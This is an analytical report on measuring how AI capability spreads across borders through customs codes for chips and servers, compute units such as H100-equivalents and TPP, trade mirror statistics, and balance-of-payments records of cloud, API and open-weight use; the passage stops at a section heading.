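# Measuring how AI capability spreads across borders: customs data, chip shipments, cloud records, API use and model downloads

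## The ways AI capability crosses a border, and what a measure must show

Artificial intelligence spreads between countries in several ways, and tracking it depends on the records it leaves. Customs officers log chip shipments, cloud companies bill their customers, chatbot companies can see roughly where their users are, and websites that distribute models count downloads. Governments use these figures to write and enforce export controls, and researchers use them to judge which countries lead and which are catching up. The figures often conflict, largely because they count different things.

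### Models and the machines that run them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them repeatedly until the model does well on a body of data such as text, images or computer code. This process is called training, and for a leading model it can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. One answer takes little processing power, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many chips for inference too. The processing power used for training or inference is usually called compute.

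Once training ends, the weights are a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 19 minutes. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most common such chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this model needs two unless the user compresses the weights.

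Most people use a hosted model, whose weights stay on its provider's servers. They reach it through an app or an API, the interface that lets other software send requests and receive outputs. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone may download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it with further training, which costs far less than training a new model from scratch. People without suitable hardware can rent it from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on the chips in its data centres.

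### Four forms of transfer

Chips are the only one of the four forms that crosses the border as a physical good. They usually travel inside servers, with a trade code and a declared value. The buyer gets general-purpose equipment that can train one model this year and run another the next. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and the exporter has little control over it for most of that time.

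A customer who rents compute sends data and instructions to a data centre in another country, the chips there do the work, and the results come back over the network. Those results can include the complete weights of a newly trained model, which the customer keeps after the rental ends. An export control that covers only physical shipments misses this. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, justified a new rule in November 2026 on the grounds that cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible" to reach advanced American computing through data centres outside the restricted countries.

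Even less crosses the border with a hosted model. The customer sends requests and receives outputs, while the provider keeps the weights and the chips and can close the account at any time. After that, the customer has only the outputs they saved. Those may still be useful, because a developer can train a second model on the first model's outputs to give it some of the same ability, a technique known as distillation.

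Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets a complete copy that nobody can recall. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue that governments that focus on compute and the most advanced closed models miss much of AI adoption, because developers, startups and public institutions now build on open weights. They are probably right that governments neglect open weights. But weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, so a download's importance depends on hardware that the download record does not cover.

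### Capability, access and use

From here on, capability means what a state, or organisations under its authority, can get done with AI. Access means the chips, accounts and files available to them, and use means what people in the country do with those resources. A ministry that has a thousand chips but hasn't unpacked them has access without use. A country where half the workforce relies on a foreign chatbot has high use, but could lose most of it within hours if the provider withdrew.

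Terms vary across the literature. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues define "AI capabilities" as the inputs a state controls: compute and connectivity, data, models and software, skilled people, and institutions able to put AI to work. This definition is closer to access in the sense above. But they distinguish these inputs from the outcomes they may enable, and hold that AI matters strategically through its use rather than through "mere possession". Their list also includes much that the four forms leave out. Shipments and downloads can show the movement of compute and models, but not whether a civil service knows how to use them.

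They also used an index of AI readiness for 2019 to 2023 to check whether countries that became more ready went on to have better digital government or broadband access. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. This is some evidence that inputs don't produce results by themselves, or at least not quickly. It has little bearing on research or military work, where the outcomes would be different and much harder to observe.

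Use can mislead in the other direction. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of working-age people in each country who use AI tools, starting from data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. The United Arab Emirates came first at 59.4%, followed by Singapore at 58.6%. The United States, home to the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, came 23rd at 26.3%. The ranking may well be a sound measure of how common AI use is, but it would be a very poor measure of what states can do, because a student using AI for homework and a scientist using it to design drugs each count as one user.

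The same gap exists for hardware, between owning chips and using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes its estimates of the compute that leading developers use from estimates of what those companies own. Even Nvidia's cloud service reportedly runs mostly on capacity that Nvidia rents from Oracle and smaller providers.

### One company, five countries

Attribution means assigning a chip, an account or a download to a particular state. This is clerical work for a crate of servers bound for a government laboratory, but other cases are difficult, as the example of a hypothetical company shows.

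A company has its headquarters in country A and its parent in country B. It rents chips in a data centre in country C. It uses those chips to adapt a model whose weights a developer in country D has published, and sells the resulting service to users in country E.

| Country | Tie to the company | Who would count the activity there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Headquarters | A regulator who goes by the customer's head office |
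| B | Ownership | A regulator who traces the ultimate parent |
| C | Location of the chips | A customs office, or a researcher listing data centres |
| D | Origin of the weights | A researcher who sorts downloads by the developer's nationality |
| E | Use | A firm that counts users by where they log in |

All five answers are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Police in C could enter the building and cut the power. Officials in B might be able to pressure the parent company, but knowing where that company is based doesn't help anyone find the chips. Adding the five records together would be worse than choosing one, because the same activity would then appear in up to five national totals.

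American rules already mix these tests. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed case-by-case licences to sell certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to list the remote users of those chips who are located in, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the test in the November rule on remote access is whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, regardless of where the data centre is.

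For the invented company, the November test depends only on A and B. If B were China, a data centre in C could need a licence for the chips it rents out, even if every chip and employee were outside China. Conversely, a French company's office in Shanghai would belong on the January list because of its location, but the November test, as the law firm describes it, would not cover it.

Download figures have a similar problem. Kaffee and Longpre report that American companies' models once drew well over half of all open-weight downloads, and that China's presence has grown fast since early 2025. They sort downloads by the country of the model's maker, which is country D. Sorting them by where the files went would give a different result.

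### Units of compute

Chips vary widely in speed, so a count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers often convert the count to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. "Dense" means the figure excludes the gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut that inflates some chips' advertised speeds.

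US export-control law uses total processing performance (TPP) instead. The definition, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value across them. As with H100e, only dense operations count.

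The H100's value follows from one of Epoch AI's conversions. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, at 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second and at 0.26 H100e. Dividing the one by the other gives an H100 about 1,970 trillion operations, or 985 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 2 × 985 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the chip performs about half as many operations, but each counts twice as much, so its TPP is about the same. For the same reason, chips usually rank in the same order by TPP as by H100e. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800 TPP, and an H100 has more than three times that. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

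Both units depend on chip specifications, which can be unreliable. For the Siyuan 590, the 512 trillion operations above give a TPP of 4,096. Press coverage of a report by the brokerage Bernstein put it at 4,493. A slide reportedly from a keynote by Cambricon's co-founder lists 345 trillion operations at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 5,520. Depending on the source, the chip is above or below the 4,800 line and counts as anywhere from 0.26 to 0.35 H100e.

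Speed is also only part of what makes a chip useful. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and is otherwise much the same chip, so Epoch AI counts the two together, but an H200 can hold a model that will not fit on an H100. BIS seems to have had memory in mind in January 2026, when it set two limits for the chips eligible for case-by-case review: a TPP below 21,000, and a ceiling on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. Even together, speed and memory do not measure capability. Two countries with 10,000 H100e each may have very different engineers, electricity supplies and models, and neither unit would reflect those differences.

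### Tests for a record

How useful a record is depends on six things: how much of the traffic it covers, which country it attributes the activity to, how well its unit converts into capability, how late it arrives, who holds it, and how easily someone could falsify it.

Gaps in coverage matter most when they are not random. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips missing from its sales data account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which is tolerable for a global total. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are thin in Russia, Iran and partly in China, all of which matter greatly for enforcing export controls. They also fill gaps elsewhere with the global average. If a country's users agree to share data at half the average rate, half of that country's raw figure is the global average. This is a reasonable way to steady a noisy estimate, but a reader comparing two countries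 may partly be comparing one of them with the global average.

The delay between a transfer and its use depends on what is transferred. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, but they may not come online until later. Sales figures for AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, can also include chips that are not yet running. Downloaded model weights can be in use within the hour. A quarterly estimate of chips and a daily count of downloads may therefore describe different points in time.

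Private companies hold most of the data, and outsiders see what those companies choose to release. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its estimates for Nvidia chips, because Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing and has disclosed some shipment totals. It has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon's chips, because the evidence is mostly indirect. For most of its estimates, the high end of the range is about twice the low end. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun the company's calculation of AI use from the original logs.

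A physical check is hard to falsify, but only on the point it covers. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave for China, which makes it difficult to pass off a fast chip as a slow one. The test doesn't show who uses the chips afterwards. For that, BIS starts from a list supplied by the applicant, who relies on what customers say about themselves. Registering a subsidiary is far cheaper than building a data centre, so a declared headquarters is less trustworthy evidence than a building full of servers, and tracing the ultimate parent only partly makes up for this. Download counts are even less reliable, because anyone can inflate them with a script that fetches the same file repeatedly, and they miss weights carried across a border on a portable drive.

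## Customs codes and trade statistics for AI hardware

Chips and the servers that hold them pass through customs, where someone has to declare their type, value and origin. Most governments publish the totals every month for free. These figures don't include rented compute, hosted models or downloaded weights, which have no customs code. They also leave out chips that a country makes and keeps, such as the Huawei processors in Chinese data centres.

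### How a shipment gets its code

Almost every country classifies traded goods by the Harmonized System (HS), a numbered list that the World Customs Organization revises about every five years. Later digits in a code narrow the category. In 8471.50, 84 stands for machinery, 8471 for computers, and the last two digits for processing units, the boxes that do the computing rather than keyboards or disk drives. Countries in the system must use the same six digits but may add their own after them. The United States uses ten digits, and the last four need not match anything in the Chinese or European tariff, so international comparisons use only the first six.

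The importer or its broker picks the code by comparing the goods with the legal text. The code depends mostly on the form in which the goods cross the border. A processor shipped by itself is classified as an integrated circuit, and one soldered to a board is classified as a computer unit or part. A processor inside a finished server is not recorded separately, because the code for the server covers it.

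Importers who are unsure which code applies to a product can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection for a ruling. In March 2026, the agency ruled on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of Nvidia hardware with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. The rack has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary central processors. The agency classified it under 8471.50.0150, so at six digits it shares a code with ordinary office servers.

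### The codes that hold AI hardware

Most AI hardware falls under one of four codes.

| HS code | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia DGX, a complete AI server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds AI chips and connects them |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics card |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | A GPU shipped on its own |

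The first three examples come from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The paper describes the GeForce card as hardware for AI training. The card can be used for that, but most buyers want it for video games.

The second code, 8471.80, covers computer units other than processing, storage, and input or output units, according to *Units for automatic data-processing machines*, a page on uktradeinfo, the British government's trade data site. An HGX baseboard is full of processors, so the code is an odd fit and a broker could reasonably choose another.

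The United States has a ten-digit customs code for GPUs, 8542.31.0040, but it isn't the best record of GPU imports. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under this code are far below the level implied by the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. They suggest that most GPUs enter the country inside graphics cards or servers, under other codes.

Imports of integrated circuits are a poor measure of a country's computing power. World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) puts American imports of integrated circuits of every kind at $39.0 billion in 2024, while Hong Kong, which has far less data-centre capacity, imported $219.3 billion. The monthly data that the Federal Reserve published with its study put American imports under the other three codes at about $128 billion for the same year.

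### Three definitions of AI trade

De Soyres and colleagues define AI trade as everything under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. They leave out 8542.31 because it mixes AI chips with other components, and the laptop code, 8471.30, because it would inflate the total. By this definition, the world traded $272 billion of AI hardware in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The three codes made up about 1% of merchandise trade in 2018 and about 2% in 2025.

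The growth was very uneven. American imports rose from $13.2 billion in January 2025 to $24.3 billion in July. Combined imports by China and Hong Kong peaked at $18.7 billion in March and fell to $9.4 billion by July, which the economists attributed to early stockpiling followed by geopolitical tension and restrictions on high-tech exports. The European Union imported only $4.5 billion in July. Taiwan's sales to the United States under these codes reached about 14% of Taiwan's GDP in the second quarter.

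The economists concede that their total could be too high or too low, because it includes ordinary servers and gaming cards but omits AI products classified under other codes.

An annex to the World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* lists about 100 six-digit customs codes for "AI-enabling" products, from argon and silicon to chip-making machines and laptops. Some products are listed only because chip factories use them, including plastic boxes, varnish, brushes and cleanroom garments. The cleanroom garments share a code with women's tracksuits of man-made fibres, and trade figures can't separate them, so every tracksuit under that code counts towards AI trade.

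Much of the list comes from comments that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, submitted to a US tariff investigation. That may be why the annex describes 8471.50, the code for AI servers, as equipment for designing and testing semiconductors. PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* reports that trade in the listed goods totaled $1.92 trillion in the first half of 2025, nearly 20% more than a year earlier and 15% of world trade.

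A third approach uses the more detailed ten-digit American codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, used a language model to judge how closely each code relates to building and running AI infrastructure. According to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the model compared each product with information about the industries that make it, then rated its relevance to AI as high, medium or low. It rated 645 of the 18,364 codes high. By this measure, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other products.

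Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that only about half of that is compute hardware. The other half is electrical, networking and cooling equipment, along with materials such as refined copper, whose import value rose 150% from 2023. Waugh rightly argues that a narrow list of semiconductor codes would miss such goods. Data centres do need copper, but traders also rushed it into the United States in 2025 ahead of a threatened tariff, so AI doesn't account for the whole rise.

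Waugh got similar results when he reworded the instructions to the model and when he used a cruder matching method that used no model. This shows that the classification is stable, but it is weaker evidence that it is right, since both methods could make the same mistake about what a copper cathode is used for.

Horwich puts AI-related imports at $379 billion in 2025, up 72.6% since 2023, but this figure may cover only part of the basket, so the 23% share is safer to use. The growth rate implies that imports rose by about $160 billion, which is too little to account for the paper's estimate that the US trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom.

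| Definition | What it counts | Size | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Soyres and colleagues | 3 six-digit codes, worldwide | $272 billion, first half of 2025 | 65% in a year |
| WTO | About 100 six-digit codes, worldwide | $1.92 trillion, first half of 2025 | Nearly 20% in a year |
| Waugh | 645 ten-digit codes, US imports only | 23% of US imports, 2025 | 73% in two years |

For the same six months, the WTO's total is seven times the Federal Reserve economists' total, but its growth rate is less than a third of theirs. The WTO's long list combines fast-growing servers with goods that would have crossed borders anyway, which lowers the growth rate. The two broad definitions give closer results for the United States alone. WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) reports that American imports of AI-enabling goods grew 38.3% in 2025 and added 5.4 percentage points to total import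 growth. Those two numbers imply that these goods made up about 14% of American imports in 2024 and 19% in 2025, not far below Waugh's 23%.

The broad lists suit an economist who wants to know how much trade depends on the AI boom. The three codes are better for judging how much computing power a country has acquired because, although they include gaming cards, almost every product they cover performs computation.

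The WTO's measure also seems to have changed during 2026. Its March figures, in slides published by Development Asia (2026), put trade in these goods at $4.18 trillion for 2025, up 21.9%. In October its chief economist put growth at 31% for the same year and 67% for the first half of 2026 (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9% as AI boom offsets*, Associated Press). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that these goods make up less than 15% of goods trade, and that all goods trade grew 15% by value in that half-year (冯, 2026, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限*).

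Those numbers don't match the old basket of goods. If the basket made up 15% of world trade in early 2025 and then grew 67% while total trade grew 15%, it would make up about 22% a year later. The WTO has probably shortened its list or changed how it counts. Joining the March and October figures into one series would produce a false trend.

### Checking one country's figures against another's

Every international shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's books and an import in another's. Economists call a comparison of the two mirror statistics. The American and Taiwanese figures should match fairly well, because neither side's valuation includes the cost of international freight. Adding up the Federal Reserve's monthly data gives this comparison, in billions of dollars:

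| HS code | July 2025, US imports | July 2025, Taiwan's exports | January–July 2025, US imports | January–July 2025, Taiwan's exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.94 | 3.86 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 1.02 | 4.63 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 2.96 | 4.79 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | 12.92 | 13.28 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The American and Taiwanese totals for July, roughly $13 billion, differ by less than 3%, but the figures for individual codes differ widely. In the American data, most of the trade was in complete processing units, while Taiwan recorded more than twice as much under the other two codes combined. Over seven months, Taiwan recorded almost four times as much under 8471.80 as the United States did. The most likely explanation is that American and Taiwanese brokers classify the same boards and servers differently.

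Following a single customs code can easily be misleading. Taiwan's exports under 8473.30, which covers computer parts, jumped from $1.0 billion in June to $4.8 billion in July, while American imports from Taiwan under the same code fell slightly. Taiwanese exporters, or their customs office, had probably moved some goods from one code to another, so the jump should not be read as a boom in computer parts.

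Adding the three codes together removes most of the problem, as de Soyres and colleagues intended, but the two countries' totals still differ. In January 2025 the United States recorded $5.1 billion and Taiwan $3.7 billion. In February the figures were $5.3 billion and $7.3 billion. Goods in transit at the end of a month explain some of these differences, but not the gap of about 15% for the whole of 2024, when Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion and the United States $47.6 billion. Some of the missing goods may have entered under a fourth code, and others may have gone to Mexico first, under paperwork that named the United States as the destination.

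Two careful statistical offices recorded figures this far apart for a trade that neither side has much reason to hide. Only a much larger gap would therefore suggest that chips had been diverted, and even then shipment-level records would be better evidence.

### Mexico, Hong Kong and "Other Asia"

Much of the hardware stops in another country for assembly on its way to the buyer. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends a board worth $250,000 to Mexico, where a contractor builds it into a server and sells it to an American data centre for $300,000. Recorded world trade rises by $550,000 for one server. If customs accepts Mexico as the country of origin, the American figures attribute all $300,000 to Mexico, although the work and parts added there were worth $50,000. Country of origin was one of the questions in the GB300 ruling.

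Mexico supplied an estimated 40% of American server imports, worth $46.9 billion over seven months, compared with $53.5 billion from Taiwan, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026). On Waugh's broader definition, Mexico is slightly ahead of Taiwan because it also makes cooling, electrical and networking equipment. According to Mexico Business News' *Mexico Becomes Eighth-Largest Exporter of AI-Enabling Goods*, Mexico is only the eighth-largest exporter on the WTO's list, at about $100 billion, while China is first at over $700 billion.

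Trade in the other direction is even easier to misread. México, ¿Cómo Vamos? (2026), a Mexican economic research group, reports that Mexico receives about a third of America's AI-related exports, more than any other country. A good part of these goods probably leaves Mexico again inside other products, so the figure does not show that Mexico is the main beneficiary of American AI hardware. Waugh believes that some of the goods cross the border several times, and de Soyres and colleagues find that Mexico sends almost all its own AI-related exports to the United States.

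Hong Kong is a different kind of stopover because traders there buy goods and resell them abroad. According to World Trade Atlas, its data do not subtract these re-exports, and they attribute shipments through such a port to the port rather than to the original producer. A third of Hong Kong's recorded chip imports in 2024 came from mainland China, which is itself a large importer of chips. De Soyres and colleagues deal with this by counting China and Hong Kong together, which is sensible, although goods that cross between the two could still be counted twice.

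For political reasons, the United Nations does not list Taiwan as a separate economy in its trade database, the source of most international comparisons. Taiwan's trade appears under "Other Asia, nes", short for "not elsewhere specified". World Trade Atlas, which uses a cleaned-up version of the UN data called BACI from the French research centre CEPII, ranks this entry as the largest chip exporter in 2024, with 23.9% of the world total, ahead of China with 17.6% and South Korea with 17.2%. A search for "Taiwan" in the same data would return nothing. Analysts usually treat "Other Asia" as Taiwan or use Taiwan's own statistics, as the Federal Reserve economists did for their comparison with the American figures.

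### From dollars to H100-equivalents

Customs records give a value in dollars, but a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. A rough conversion needs two assumptions:

H100e = V × s ÷ p

Here V is the value of the trade, s is the share of that value that is AI hardware, and p is the price of one H100e of computing power, including its share of the server's price.

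US imports are a better starting point than world trade because most of the hardware has reached its destination and there is less double counting. In the first half of 2025, the United States imported $105.6 billion of goods under the three codes. No published figure gives the share of these imports that was AI hardware, so we assume a range of 50% to 90%.

The price per H100e depends on the mix of products. If every AI server held eight H100s and cost $320,000, one H100e would cost $40,000. At the other extreme, all the money would go on Nvidia's GB200 racks, the generation before the GB300. Each rack has 72 GPUs worth about 2.5 H100e apiece, or 180 H100e in total, so at $3.6 million a rack, one H100e would cost $20,000. Nvidia does not publish prices for these systems, so the server and rack prices are round-number assumptions.

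| Case | AI share | Price per H100e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | $40,000 | 1.3 million H100e |
| Middle | 70% | $30,000 | 2.5 million H100e |
| High | 90% | $20,000 | 4.8 million H100e |

The high figure is 3.6 times the low one, compared with a factor of about two for most of Epoch AI's estimates. Customs data are therefore useful for checking such estimates but a poor substitute for them where both exist.

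The uncertainty is greater for China because export controls have changed which chips it can buy. *The H20 Problem*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites orders worth over $16 billion for more than 1.3 million H20s, or about $12,300 each. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. It can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.15 H100e, so the whole order would come to about 195,000 H100e, at $82,000 per H100e excluding servers. At the GB200 price, $16 billion would buy 800,000 H100e. An analyst who saw only the dollars and assumed the newest chips would therefore overstate the computing power by a factor of four. The H20 has a lot of fast memory, which makes it better at inference than its speed suggests, but it is still far worse than a GB200 for training.

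Prices also change over time. World goods trade grew 15% by value in the first half of 2026, but only 3.5% on the WTO's volume measure. Much of the difference must be higher prices or a weaker dollar. Trade figures alone therefore can't show whether a 67% rise in the value of AI-related trade reflects a considerably smaller rise in the number of chips, or a larger rise in computing power because buyers moved to chips with more computing power per dollar.

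### Would a separate code help?

No six-digit code in the current HS, the 2022 edition, separates AI accelerators (chips built or adapted for AI) from other processors. The American GPU code comes closest among ordinary tariff lines, but it includes gaming chips. It also misses AI chips that are not GPUs, such as Google's TPUs, and any chip already installed in a server.

A newer American tariff is more precise. In January 2026, alongside the rule on chip sales to China, the US government announced a semiconductor tariff under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff narrowly targets the same advanced AI products as that rule, with broad exceptions for goods that will be used in the United States. Importers now have to know whether their goods fall within the tariff, whatever HS code they carry. If customs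 published the amounts, including exempt goods, this could become a valuable record, though it would cover only one country and only the chips that the tariff describes.

The next edition of the HS takes effect in January 2028. If it gave accelerators their own six-digit code, every country in the system would have to report them separately, but the figures could not be extended back before 2028. Each new edition also breaks existing data series. WTO's *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) already has two versions of its list, one for the 2017 codes and one for the 2022 codes.

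A code for the chips alone would also have the same weakness as the American GPU code, because most chips would still arrive inside servers. Customs offices could address this by asking declarants to state how many accelerators each server or board contains and their total processing performance. Exporters of controlled chips already have to calculate total processing performance to know whether they need a licence. Analysts could then convert trade figures into computing power without guessing prices, although they would still depend on honest declarations.

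## Trade in services statistics and the missing record of digital delivery

Nobody declares a hosted model or a rented server at customs, so official statistics record them only when someone pays. The payments appear in the balance of payments, a country's account of its transactions with the rest of the world, which central banks and statistical offices compile under a common manual from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The account covers sales between residents of different countries, so it leaves out domestic sales and anything supplied for free.

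### Where AI falls in the balance of payments

The IMF released a pre-edited version of the seventh edition of its balance of payments manual (BPM7) in March 2025. A late draft of the services chapter, *Services Account*, puts most AI sales under computer services, a category that also includes custom software and computer repairs. The examples given there include cloud computing, virtual assistants and chatbots. But the draft puts chatbots that summarise information or translate under information services, alongside news agencies and search engines. ChatGPT fits both descriptions, so two statistical offices could classify the same subscription differently. Both categories fall under the same broader heading, so the difference disappears at that level.

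The other main category is charges for the use of intellectual property. Which category applies depends on what the buyer is allowed to do with the software. A bank that pays to run a model for its own staff is buying a computer service. A cloud provider that pays the same developer for the right to distribute copies is paying for the use of intellectual property.

Rented compute can also be recorded in more than one statistical category. Computing sold on demand is a computer service. But the draft of another chapter, the IMF's *Digitalisation*, treats a customer with a long-term contract for a dedicated server as the server's owner if the customer bears the operating risk. The contract is then a financial lease, which statisticians treat as a loan. AI developers often reserve whole clusters of chips for years, so some very large rentals could drop out of the services figures.

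No category isolates AI, because services are classified by type and not by the technology behind them. Accounting delivered entirely over the internet is still accounting, even if a model does most of it. A server rented to train a model is in the same category as one that hosts a shop's website. During the consultation on the digitalisation chapter, someone pointed out that its section on AI didn't mention AI services. The drafters proposed adding the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

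### Surveys and payment records

Statistical offices get most of their figures on services trade by asking firms what they bought from and sold to foreigners. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) asks about cloud computing and data storage as a single item. This item rose from 4% of American computer services exports in 2006 to 22% in 2024, and from 1% to 22% of imports, according to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft by IMF staff with contributions from BEA and other statistical agencies. The item is probably the closest thing to an official American figure for trade in rented compute, but it also includes ordinary file storage and every other use of the cloud.

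BEA asked about cloud computing separately in its 2019 and 2024 surveys of American multinationals, but few companies answered. Some that didn't sell cloud services reported sales anyway, because they had moved their own computer systems to the cloud and counted the revenue they thought this had brought in. A question about AI would probably produce worse data, since almost any software company can say it sells AI.

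European figures are no better. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked member states in September 2025 what they could measure, and about half replied. Those that did reported serious difficulty collecting data on most cross-border cloud activity, and many use tax registrations to decide which country a payment went to. Surveys of firms also tend to miss households, so a student's monthly chatbot subscription may go uncounted even though it is an import. Records of international payments can help, but they often show only where the bill came from, and the chips and the developer may both be in other countries.

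### A subscription billed through a third country

Suppose a Brazilian company pays $1 million a year for API access to an American developer's model. The developer's Irish subsidiary signs the contract and sends the bill, and the model runs in a Finnish affiliate's data centre. The Irish subsidiary pays the American parent for the right to distribute the model, pays the Finnish affiliate for computing, and sends its remaining profit to the parent.

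| Payment | Amount | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil to Ireland | $1,000,000 | Computer services |
| Ireland to United States | $700,000 | Charges for the use of intellectual property |
| Ireland to Finland | $200,000 | Computer services |
| Ireland to United States | $100,000 | Dividends, which are not trade |

The $1 million sale adds $1.9 million to recorded world trade in services, much as the server assembled in Mexico appeared twice in the goods figures. Brazil's statistics show an import from Ireland and nothing from the United States or Finland.

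The draft guidance would have Brazil do roughly this. For hosted software, the partner country is that of the company that signed the contract. For rented servers, the guidance would ideally credit the country where the computing takes place, but it recommends following the payments in practice, because even providers can't always tell where a job ran. It also warns of billing centres in Luxembourg that send cloud invoices for companies with neither a headquarters nor cloud-related intellectual property there.

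Tax planning makes this worse. The guidance cites a 2020 IMF working paper by Baer, Lee and Tebrake, which reports that Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 53% of OECD computer services exports in 2016 but only 2% of OECD GDP. Using such figures to estimate where computing power is located would greatly overstate both countries' shares.

If the developer instead sold access through a Brazilian subsidiary with its own servers in Brazil, the customer's $1 million would be a domestic sale rather than an import. The only cross-border payments Brazil would record are those the subsidiary sent abroad, such as a licence fee or a dividend. If the customer signs with a foreign provider, the purchase still counts as an import, even if the customer chooses a data centre in Brazil. The customer could be using the same model for the same work in each case.

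### Free accounts and free weights

Free services create a more basic difficulty, often called the zero-price problem. Statisticians value what a company produces at the price it charges, and a free chatbot account has a price of zero. If five million people in Kenya used a foreign chatbot for free, and each cost the provider $1 a month in computing, Kenya would receive $60 million of computing a year and record none of it as imports.

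If the provider recovers that cost through paid subscriptions, part of a German subscriber's payment covers the computing that Kenyans use, and that part is recorded in Germany's imports. If it sells advertising, a Kenyan bank that buys an advert is importing advertising services, which are classified with consulting and other professional services. Users also give the provider data, but under the draft digitalisation chapter, agreeing to data collection doesn't count as supplying a service, so exchanging data for free use isn't counted as trade.

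The draft suggests an optional extra account that would value free services from platforms funded by advertising and data. A country that compiled one might get a rough idea of how much free AI its households use. But this estimate of household consumption would be separate from the trade figures and would provide little information about companies or ministries.

A free download of model weights adds nothing to measured trade. If a developer spends $50 million on a model and then publishes the weights, its country can still count the $50 million as investment in software, because under the draft rules a company can own an asset that it gives away. When a university in Vietnam downloads the weights, neither country records a sale. Vietnam's imports rise only if the university buys something from abroad to use with the model, such as technical support or cloud computing time. A $20,000 cloud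 bill would be recorded as computer services, the same category as a bill for storing student records.

A government that used imports of computer services to track access to AI could record a decline even if access stayed the same or improved. If the Brazilian company replaced its API subscription with downloaded weights run on computers it already owned, Brazil's imports would fall by $1 million. The company might still be able to do everything it did before, and no foreign provider could cut off its access.

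### The lapsed moratorium on customs duties

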